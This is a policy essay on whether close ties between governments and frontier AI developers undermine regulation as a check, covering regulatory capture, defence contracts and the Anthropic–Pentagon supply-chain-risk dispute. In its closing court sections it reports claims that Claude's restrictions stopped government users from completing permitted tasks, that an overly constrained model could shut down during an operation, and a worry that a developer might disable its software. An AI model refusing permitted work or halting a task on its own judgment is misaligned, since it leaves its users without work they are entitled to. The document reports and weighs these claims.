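# State–Industry Fusion as an Objection to Frontier AI Regulation

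## Frontier AI companies, their regulators and the idea of a check

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is general-purpose if it has many different uses, such as writing software, summarising a contract or helping with a chemistry problem. The definition is relative, so the models that fit it change quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from March 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0, Meta's Llama 3.3, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok-3 and models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. No model appears on both lists, but all three companies on the newer list are also on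 the older one.

The companies that train such models are called frontier developers, or labs for short. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills, codes and proposals on frontier AI. According to the paper, only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and ability to raise money that frontier work requires. Largely the same few companies gave lawmakers their views on all nine.

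Some people already regard these companies as powerful, only partly because of their money. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own. A private company thus made a decision that affected the security of nearly everyone who uses a computer. A few months later Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

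The developers covered by California's frontier AI law also have far more money than the US government unit that tests frontier models. The law applies only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, about fifty times the unit's annual budget of $10 million, as reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised a different kind of power, finding in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the often weaker organisations that use their systems.

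### What frontier regulation can consist of

Proposals to regulate frontier AI range from paperwork to a government veto. It helps to ask who would decide, under each one, whether a model is released.

The published safety plan is a light form of check. The company sets out which severe harms its model could contribute to (a biological weapon, say, or a large cyberattack), how it tests for them, what it does to lower the risk and how it guards the model against theft. The published version usually leaves out commercial secrets. CSIS found a measure of this kind in all nine of the frameworks it compared. The company still makes every decision, but outsiders can compare what it does with what it promised.

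Incident reporting rules also require companies to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. Several US state laws and bills give them fifteen days, or twenty-four hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Bommasani and colleagues favour such reports because even a perfect safety policy will not prevent every harm, and because existing regulators could act on some of the reported problems without any new AI law.

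Testing means finding out what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, while auditing means checking whether the company kept to its own plan. Company staff, a hired outsider or a public body could do either job, and it matters a good deal which of them does. Bommasani and colleagues describe their general approach as "trust but verify", meaning that policy should draw on what the companies know and also give somebody independent the means to confirm it. Amid industry opposition, legislators in California and New York removed compulsory outside evaluation from their bills, though Illinois kept it.

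Licences and blocking powers go further, because they take the release decision partly out of the company's hands. Under a licence the company has to wait for a yes. Under a blocking power it may go ahead unless the authority says no. The developers themselves disagree about both, as Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues found in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (2026), a comparison of five companies' public positions:

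- Anthropic wants a new agency that could test frontier models and block a release that carries a significant risk of catastrophic harm.
- Microsoft proposed licences in 2023, both for deploying a model and for the data centres that train it.
- Google would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision, and would give the government no discretionary power to block.
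- OpenAI would build up the existing US testing body, without saying whether that body should be able to halt a release.
- Meta rejects review before release altogether, on the ground that a delay of even a month could cost the United States its lead.

*Check Before Launch*, a proposal from the US think tank Third Way, would have that same testing body decide whether each model is safe to release. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills.

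Lawmakers also have to choose what to regulate. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) argued for regulating large developers as companies, with less emphasis on particular models or uses, because this would do the most to show policymakers and the public how serious the risks are. Under that plan, a regulator would deal with the same few firms year after year, much as a bank supervisor does.

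### The case for regulation as a check

The democratic argument for regulating frontier AI companies applies even if they are well run. A company's directors answer to its owners, who can replace them and who mostly want the company to do well. People who own no shares but are affected by the company's models have no comparable influence. An elected legislature sets a regulator's mandate and budget, legislators can question its head in public, and courts can overturn its actions if it exceeds its legal powers. So if a regulator can demand a safety plan or stop a release, part of the decision moves to officials who ultimately answer to voters. The public's influence over those officials is indirect and often slow, but it is greater than its influence over a company's board.

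The obvious alternative is to let the companies police themselves. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, fathomai objected that this makes the regulator and the regulated the same party. The public then has no say in the standards, and the only real penalty is a damaged reputation. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, ABC News reported.

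The British government gave a more practical reason for public involvement when it founded its own testing institute. According to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, developers' safety research follows no common standard of quality, and some national security tests require sensitive knowledge that only governments have. This argument supports public testers in particular, and it would hold even if every company were sincere.

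Eighty percent of US adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if that slows progress, according to Lawfare, a legal and security publication. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for regulation too. This support doesn't show whether a regulator would hold a company back. Judging that requires some idea of what a check is.

A check is a body that can find out what a power-holder does, has an independent motive to oppose it when needed, and has the power to do so effectively. All three conditions are familiar from fields unrelated to AI.

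Knowledge means the body can learn the facts without taking the power-holder's word for them. The US road safety agency, for example, crashes cars into walls with test dummies inside, analyses the data and publishes it.

Independent motive means that the people in the body do not gain or lose along with those they oversee. FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision, tries to secure this by requiring public members of its board to outnumber industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that concerns remain despite this rule, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest of their own.

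Effective power means that a refusal has consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep a new medicine off the market until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe and works.

A body needs all three, and weakness in one tends to weaken the others. An inspector who can enter a factory only with the owner's consent will see only what the owner is willing to show, so a lack of power leads to a lack of knowledge. A regulator can have an independent motive without being hostile. It can work courteously with a company for years and still be a check on it if its officials are willing to say no when it matters and have little to lose by doing so.

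### The public bodies involved

Of the four public bodies that often come up in arguments about frontier AI, only the EU AI Office has legal power over a developer's decision to release a model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the unit of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, chiefly for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By October 2026 the government had renamed it, and its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It works through voluntary agreements and cannot compel a company to do anything. It is also the industry's main point of contact in government and has the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which fits poorly with the condition of independent motive.

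The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, often before release. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of statutory access to models and of a power to stop. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, has called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

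The National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models are good enough at hacking to qualify for early government access, but companies take part voluntarily and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

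The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that access can extend to source code and that a developer that refuses it faces a fine.

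Although the American bodies lack compulsory powers, the US government can still restrict access to models. In June 2026 it used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. But CAISI does not hold that power, and restricting access by nationality is a poor way to deal with a model that is unsafe for everyone.

Even the EU AI Office prefers to start by talking to developers. The European Commission calls its technical dialogues with them a "first tool of choice" and expects to continue or intensify them. But the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

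The objection is that frontier regulation requires close, lasting ties between a government and a few companies, and that these ties make the companies the government's partners. Public and private power would then merge, and neither could check the other.

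## What state–industry fusion means and how the objection runs

State–industry fusion would leave organisations such as Google and the US Commerce Department legally separate, but they would stop acting against each other. The objection therefore needs a definition that makes it possible to tell when this has happened.

State–industry fusion exists when a state and companies depend on each other so much that neither will act against the other when its public role requires it. Fusion requires both dependence and inaction, so a government that relies heavily on a company but still fines it does not qualify. Nor does a government that goes easy on a company it could easily do without, perhaps out of laziness or a principled dislike of regulation.

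The state's public role here is to enforce its laws against anyone who breaks them. Companies also have a public role, since they can challenge unlawful orders in court, refuse to help with abuses of power, or tell the public what officials asked of them. If a company stops doing these things because it needs the government's goodwill, citizens lose some protection against that government.

People often disagree about what a public role requires. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, suggests in ProMarket that one could look for the public interest in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. By that standard, an enforcer should act when a statute requires it to. The standard is less useful for frontier AI in the United States, where there is so far little federal law to enforce.

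### Regulatory capture and its standard of proof

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry can profit from the state's power to coerce, which no company has, by seeking subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products (or promote complementary ones), and fixed prices.

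Barriers to entry are often more attractive to an industry than cash from the government, because every newcomer will claim a share of the cash. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such arrangements because each of them loses only a little and has no reason to study the subject, while the companies have a lot at stake and organise.

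Stigler's best-known test concerned the weight limits that every US state placed on trucks in the early 1930s. He found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail journey was longer, so trucks took less business from the railways. In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Carrigan and Coglianese discuss the rival explanation that long rail journeys may be typical of thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. They add that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas within about a decade of Stigler's article, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which industries keep regulation as a barrier against competitors.

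Weak evidence of this kind led Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, to propose a stricter standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

- say what the public interest was, in terms that evidence or argument could refute
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move

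One example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new railway commission. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railways' view. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof of capture, but it proves only that Olney predicted capture.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation less useful but still better than nothing. Capture can also mean loosening rules, which they call corrosive capture.

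Fusion differs from capture in that influence runs in both directions, not only from the industry to the regulator. Unlike capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, it also does not require intent. An official may decide to spare an important supplier without hearing from the company. The two can coincide, however. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but backs off because the industry threatens political or legal retaliation. A company that deliberately threatens to withdraw a vital service does much the same.

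Because fusion requires no intent, it is easier to allege than regulatory capture is. It should still have a standard of proof, and Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture can be adapted. The critic would have to show that the law called for action, that officials had the facts and powers they needed, and that they held back because they depended on the company. The last is the hardest to show, because officials rarely write such a reason down, and weak evidence or a general dislike of regulation would lead to the same inaction. The absence of CAISI sanctions against the labs is no evidence of fusion, because CAISI lacks the power to impose them.

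### Nationalisation, corporatism and ordinary contracts

Nationalisation means that the state owns or commands a company. Some writers expect frontier AI to be nationalised. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a lab that withholds a model because of the model's hacking ability has already conceded the main premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential to leave to a private company. Partial ownership is a milder form. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* suggests that governments that supply computing power may ask for shares in return, and that this could suit AI companies that lack public legitimacy.

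Fusion is harder to notice than nationalisation. A nationalised lab has no independence left to lose, and everyone knows whom to blame for what it does. Under fusion, the company keeps its own shareholders and directors, so it still looks separate from the state, as if the state could discipline it and the company could take the state to court.

Corporatism is organised bargaining between the government and large interest groups, usually employers' associations and trade unions. In post-war Austria, for example, these groups negotiated over wages and prices for much of the economy. The ties are close and last for decades, but the parties bargain because their interests conflict, and any of them can refuse a deal. Trade unions also act as a counterweight to business, which a relationship between a security agency and three AI labs lacks.

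In an ordinary contract, the state can buy from someone else next time. A ministry that rents office software is just a customer, even if it pays a great deal. A contract contributes to fusion only if switching suppliers becomes so difficult that the ministry starts to protect the one it has.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a government owns all the shares of a water company. A separate regulator fines the company for every sewage spill and publishes the results, and the company's managers fight some of the fines in court. Despite full state ownership, this is not fusion, because the regulator and the company still act against each other whenever they should. It would start to become fusion if the minister who holds the shares could persuade the regulator to drop a case. Judging a particular case therefore requires looking at which body has the duty to act and who can influence it, because "the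 state" is too coarse a term.

Now suppose that a private company runs the only satellite network an army can use to communicate. The company has no public shareholders and gets most of its revenue from private customers. One of its factories pollutes a river. If the environmental inspectors prosecute, there is no fusion, however much the army needs the satellites. If the defence ministry gets them to drop the case, the state has failed as a regulator. This is still only half of fusion, because the state depends on the company but the company could defy the government without much risk to itself.

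If the state will not act against a company, regulation does not restrain that company, whether or not the company would stand up to the state. The objection's main conclusion therefore depends only on the state's unwillingness to act. The company's unwillingness to stand up to the state matters for the further worry that companies will no longer resist government abuses.

Close contact between a government and a lab does not always lead to either half of fusion. Anthropic and the US government, for example, have each acted against the other. The Commerce Department imposed the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount. Anthropic went to court after the Defense Department designated it a supply chain risk, and won a preliminary injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. This is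 only one company, though, and its relations with the government may be unusually bad.

### Power that runs in both directions

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) reject the idea that states and technology companies are rivals, with one side's gain being the other's loss, which is how they are often treated in writing on the subject. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does, in politics, economics or technology. From this definition they derive four modes of power, and they describe a case for each.

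| Mode | Some of the means | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Company weakens state | Moving abroad to avoid rules, keeping model details secret, lobbying | Political interference through Meta's platforms in the US and Russia |
| State weakens company | Fines, antitrust law, compulsory audits, cutting off energy or computing power | The EU's digital laws and AI Act |
| Company strengthens state | Surveillance and military tools, economic growth, compliance with the law | DeepSeek in China |
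| State strengthens company | Subsidies, priority access to chips, protection from antitrust law | US policy in Trump's second term |

In these terms, fusion means that both strengthening modes are at work while both weakening modes have stopped, even where the law or the public interest calls for them. Singh and Reuel do not say when this happens. Their framework classifies individual actions, and they acknowledge that it does not measure power or cover how each side later reacts to the other. In one of their examples, a company that helps with surveillance strengthens the government at first, but the government may eventually be unable to manage without the company. The objection is largely about this later stage.

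In the table, Singh and Reuel count obeying the law among the ways a company strengthens the state. A regulator does gain power when companies obey its rules, but this happens whenever regulation succeeds. Mutual strengthening is therefore too common for objectors to treat it as a sign of fusion by itself.

### The argument in five premises

The objection can be set out as follows:

1. To oversee frontier models, a government needs continuing access and expertise, and the companies control both.
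2. The resulting relationship makes the state and the companies depend on each other.
3. A state that depends on a company will not act against it when it should.
4. The joined power of state and companies faces less outside control than either would face alone.
5. Regulation is what brings this about.

Therefore, regulation is no check on frontier AI companies.

None of these premises seems absurd, but the steps between them are weaker than they look. For example, the state can need access to a company without becoming dependent on it. A tax office needs a company's accounts every year but does not depend on the company, because it can demand them and penalise a refusal. Needing access creates dependence mainly where the company may refuse, as it may with CAISI and UK AISI but not with the EU AI Office. The premise also does not explain why the company would need the state, which requires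 something more, such as large contracts, a licence or protection from foreign competitors.

People wronged by a company normally turn to the state, and people wronged by the state can sometimes find an ally in a company. The claim about outside control is that after fusion, neither will help. But courts, legislatures, journalists and foreign governments would remain, and most of them do not depend on an AI lab in the way a defence ministry might. So the claim requires either that fusion spreads to them or that they are too weak to make up for the loss.

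Premise 5 turns a worry about close ties into an objection to regulation. Without it, the other four premises would still describe a real danger, but that danger might be just as great in a country that had no AI regulation and whose army bought AI.

Even if all five premises hold to some extent, "no check" is a strong conclusion. A state might hold back from enforcement in the two or three gravest cases and still routinely enforce its reporting rules. This would be a serious failure, perhaps the most serious kind, but the public could still be better off than with no regulation. In that case, it would be what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture rather than strong capture.

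### Who holds which premise

No single author listed here puts forward the whole argument. Its parts come from two camps that want nearly opposite things.

One camp is critical of the industry. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, argued in 2025 that official interest in extreme AI risks had cemented the government's relationships with the technology industry. It noted that most safety efforts were voluntary and led by industry, and that the American and British safety institutes had worked with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI on testing. In its view, this showed that companies had convinced the government to be guided by industry expertise. These claims amount to premise 1 and much of premise 2.

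Academic writers on concentrated power come closest to premises 3 and 4. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue that corporate and state interests are coalescing, and that this threatens the rule of law, independent oversight and accountability. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. These included violations or disputed readings of existing law, and appeals to the national interest that served to justify capture. The count reflects what journalists report, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. News articles will also seldom settle the narrower question of whether a regulator held back because the state needed a company.

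The other camp consists of market liberals, who want less regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published the essay *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* credits him with observing that large AI companies often write the rules that benefit them. Lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, likewise expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape rules that should constrain them, and would rather rely on general law, such as fraud and liability law.

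Thus both camps accept premise 1, but only the market liberals blame regulation. Another R Street Institute essay uses the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain how even sincere safety campaigners could contribute. Baptists support laws against selling alcohol on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell it illegally, support them because the laws remove their legal competitors. The essay casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers, who gain when costly rules burden smaller rivals. The libertarian magazine Reason comes closer to describing fusion when it objects to endless governance processes in which officials, industry leaders and citizen groups work together in "cozy cronyism".

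Market liberals also worry about what the state would do with its new influence. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* argues that a licence gives officials a tool for making companies follow the government's preferences, including on speech. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports Thierer's warning that stopping unlicensed developers would require "Orwellian" surveillance. Both points support the idea that the combined power of state and industry is hard to control, though here the main danger comes from the government.

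AI Now would reject premise 5 and the conclusion. It warns that weak regulation can legitimise the industry's behaviour, but it proposes more demanding regulation, with clear prohibitions, testing before release and strict antitrust enforcement. It also notes that much of the industry fought SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That resistance is hard to explain if companies expected regulation to make them the state's favoured partners. A market liberal could answer that companies support regulation only when they have written it themselves.

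The whole objection therefore requires combining AI Now's account of how the ties arose with the market liberals' account of who is to blame. The two accounts can be combined, but they fit together badly, because the ties AI Now describes grew out of voluntary cooperation at a time when the US government had hardly any binding rules for frontier AI.

### An illustration of when a dependent state acts

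According to Premise 3, a dependent state will not act, but dependence comes in degrees. A simple example shows how dependent a state might have to be before it will not act. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has broken a safety rule. A sanction would bring the public a gain of 100, including the deterrence of other companies, and would cost 20 to enforce. The government also uses the developer's models, and the developer would withdraw them if sanctioned. The government imposes the sanction if the gain exceeds the enforcement cost plus the loss from the withdrawal.

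| Situation | Gain | Enforcement cost | Loss that the enforcer counts | Net | Does the state act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal would cost the state 50 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Withdrawal would cost the state 90 | 100 | 20 | 90 | −10 | No |
| As above, but a rival supplier halves the loss | 100 | 20 | 45 | 35 | Yes |
| Withdrawal would cost 90, but the enforcer does not count it | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 | Yes |

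A state that would lose 50 is already quite dependent, but it still acts. It stops acting when the loss exceeds 80, though it may act again if it can replace its suppliers or if the enforcer is separate from the user.

Both fit into one formula. Let *L* be the full loss from withdrawal, *s* the share that remains after the state switches to another supplier, and *w* the weight the enforcer gives the loss. The net result is 100 − 20 − *w* × *s* × *L*. With a loss of 90, the state acts as long as *w* × *s* is below about 0.89, so a rival that could replace an eighth of the service would be enough to make it act. With a loss of 400, even a rival that replaced half of the service would leave a loss of 200, and the state would not act. An enforcer that gives the loss no weight acts in every case, so separation is the more robust remedy if dependence becomes very deep.

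The example assumes that the developer would certainly withdraw. If the chance is only one in two, the expected loss falls from 90 to 45 and the state acts. A developer that earns much of its revenue from the government would hurt itself by leaving, so its threat to leave is less believable. This is a problem for the objection, which relies on the developer and the state depending on each other. However, if the regulator orders the withdrawal of the model that the army uses, the loss is certain whether or not the developer makes a threat.

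Who bears the loss also matters. If the 90 is real harm to the public, such as hospitals losing a system they rely on, then sparing the company looks right in this one case. A separate enforcer would count a net gain of 80 while leaving the public 10 worse off. The best argument for separation concerns later cases. A company that knows the state will not act when the loss exceeds 80 has good reason to make itself that hard to replace, and it can then break the rule again.

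How easily a government can replace its suppliers depends partly on the market. The R Street Institute's essay on bootleggers and Baptists offers evidence against the objection. It reports that leadership at the frontier has alternated between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. A government in such a market should be able to switch suppliers, at least for ordinary uses. But the objectors can use Stigler's theory to reply that if established companies obtain rules that keep new competitors out, regulation itself would leave the state with fewer suppliers, and *s* would rise.

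An enforcer can be formally separate from the defence ministry without being fully independent of it. The two may have separate budgets but answer to the same president, who wants the army to keep its models. The enforcer's *w* is then between zero and one, and the president's influence over the enforcer's budget and appointments may matter more than its legal mandate.

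## Defence contracts and the state as customer

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI from several frontier developers. If the objection is right, dependence should be easy to find in defence contracting, because a military that relies on a model has an obvious reason to protect the company that trains it.

A defence contract brings a developer not only revenue but also credentials that help it sell elsewhere. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the dispute described below. In June 2025 the government gave Anthropic's model, Claude, the highest cloud security certification for unclassified work. Defence contractors built Claude into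 their own products, which made them Anthropic's customers too.

The state gets a capability it would struggle to build itself, then finds it hard to replace. Contractors write software around one model, and the defence department and its cloud providers test every new version before anyone may use it in operations. A rival's model has to pass the same tests. When the government ordered agencies to drop Claude in early 2026, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not know how much it relied on the model. Trade associations told the court that their members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

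A developer in Anthropic's position can't cut off an army overnight the way a satellite company can. Once the department has installed Claude on its own systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The department depends on Anthropic mainly for the next model, so a withdrawal would do little harm in the first month and more as the installed version aged. The state would therefore have some time to find a replacement.

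### The agreements and their terms

The main agreements since 2025 differ more in their terms of use than in their size. A ceiling is the most the department can spend under an agreement, and actual spending may be much lower.

| Date | Agreement | Ceiling or price | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, supplied through partner companies | Part of the partners' contracts | Allows foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations; forbids lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
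| June–July 2025 | Separate Defense Department agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | $200 million each | Anthropic kept its two prohibitions |
| August 2025 | Anthropic's agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government | A nominal $1 | Anthropic's government usage policy |
| From late 2025 | GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform | Varies by supplier | The department demands "all lawful uses" |
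| February 2026 | OpenAI's agreement on classified systems | Not published | All lawful purposes, with limits that OpenAI calls red lines |

Anthropic's agreement of July 2025 ran for two years and was worth at most $100 million a year. In February 2026, when Anthropic refused the department's terms, it put its annualised revenue at about $14 billion. The agreement therefore came to roughly 0.7 percent of revenue, even if the department spent the full amount. The share has probably fallen since, because the government's lawyers cited reports of Anthropic's revenue growth in April and June. A company can easily forgo 0.7 percent of its revenue, so the money in this contract could hardly have made Anthropic dependent on the department.

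The state has more leverage over Anthropic through the company's other customers than through its own contract. Anthropic estimated that a full ban would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of two billion would be twenty times the contract's annual ceiling. Anthropic made the estimate for its own lawsuit and had reason to put it high, but even a quarter of that loss would be five times the ceiling.

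### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

For two years the department accepted Anthropic's prohibitions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition and could not see how the department used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law predates what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department held that the military, not its vendors,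 decides how to fight within the law. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

An incident that month added to the distrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post on the litigation, describes media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the use of Anthropic's technology in the operation to capture Venezuela's president. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use.

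Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers the military and the second that the military can't do without it.

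Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies like the Defense Department six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. The government more typically uses this designation for companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

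Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within days, and Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. But on the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government also kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, the company's model with strong hacking abilities. By mid-April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun to deploy it.

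OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. OpenAI says the agreement permits all lawful purposes but rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, called the deal's safety arrangements "safety theater". If OpenAI's limits are as firm as it says, the department accepted from one company roughly what it had punished another for requesting. The limits may instead only restate existing law, in which case the department got the terms it had wanted from the start.

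### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August.

Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin thought that the continued negotiations and the interest in Mythos were hard to reconcile with a real fear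 of sabotage. She also held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before designating it, and that the law in question covers sabotage by an "adversary", which Anthropic was not. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supply in wartime. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one.

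The 2018 law defines risk more broadly. It covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. The majority found it enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The judges also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, as Stanciuc reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). One such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority was more worried about what might happen in battle. It took seriously the prospect that an overly constrained model could shut down and make an operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s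 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On free speech, the majority disagreed with Lin about motive. It found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favours AI regulation. The two courts' rulings on the statutes are easier to reconcile, since the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at subversive acts carried out by deception, and thought it could not cover a contractor that openly enforces its contract terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly argues that the majority turned a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern applies to other suppliers too.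 On the majority's reading, a supplier with honest motives and a published usage policy can still be a security risk if the department considers the policy too restrictive.

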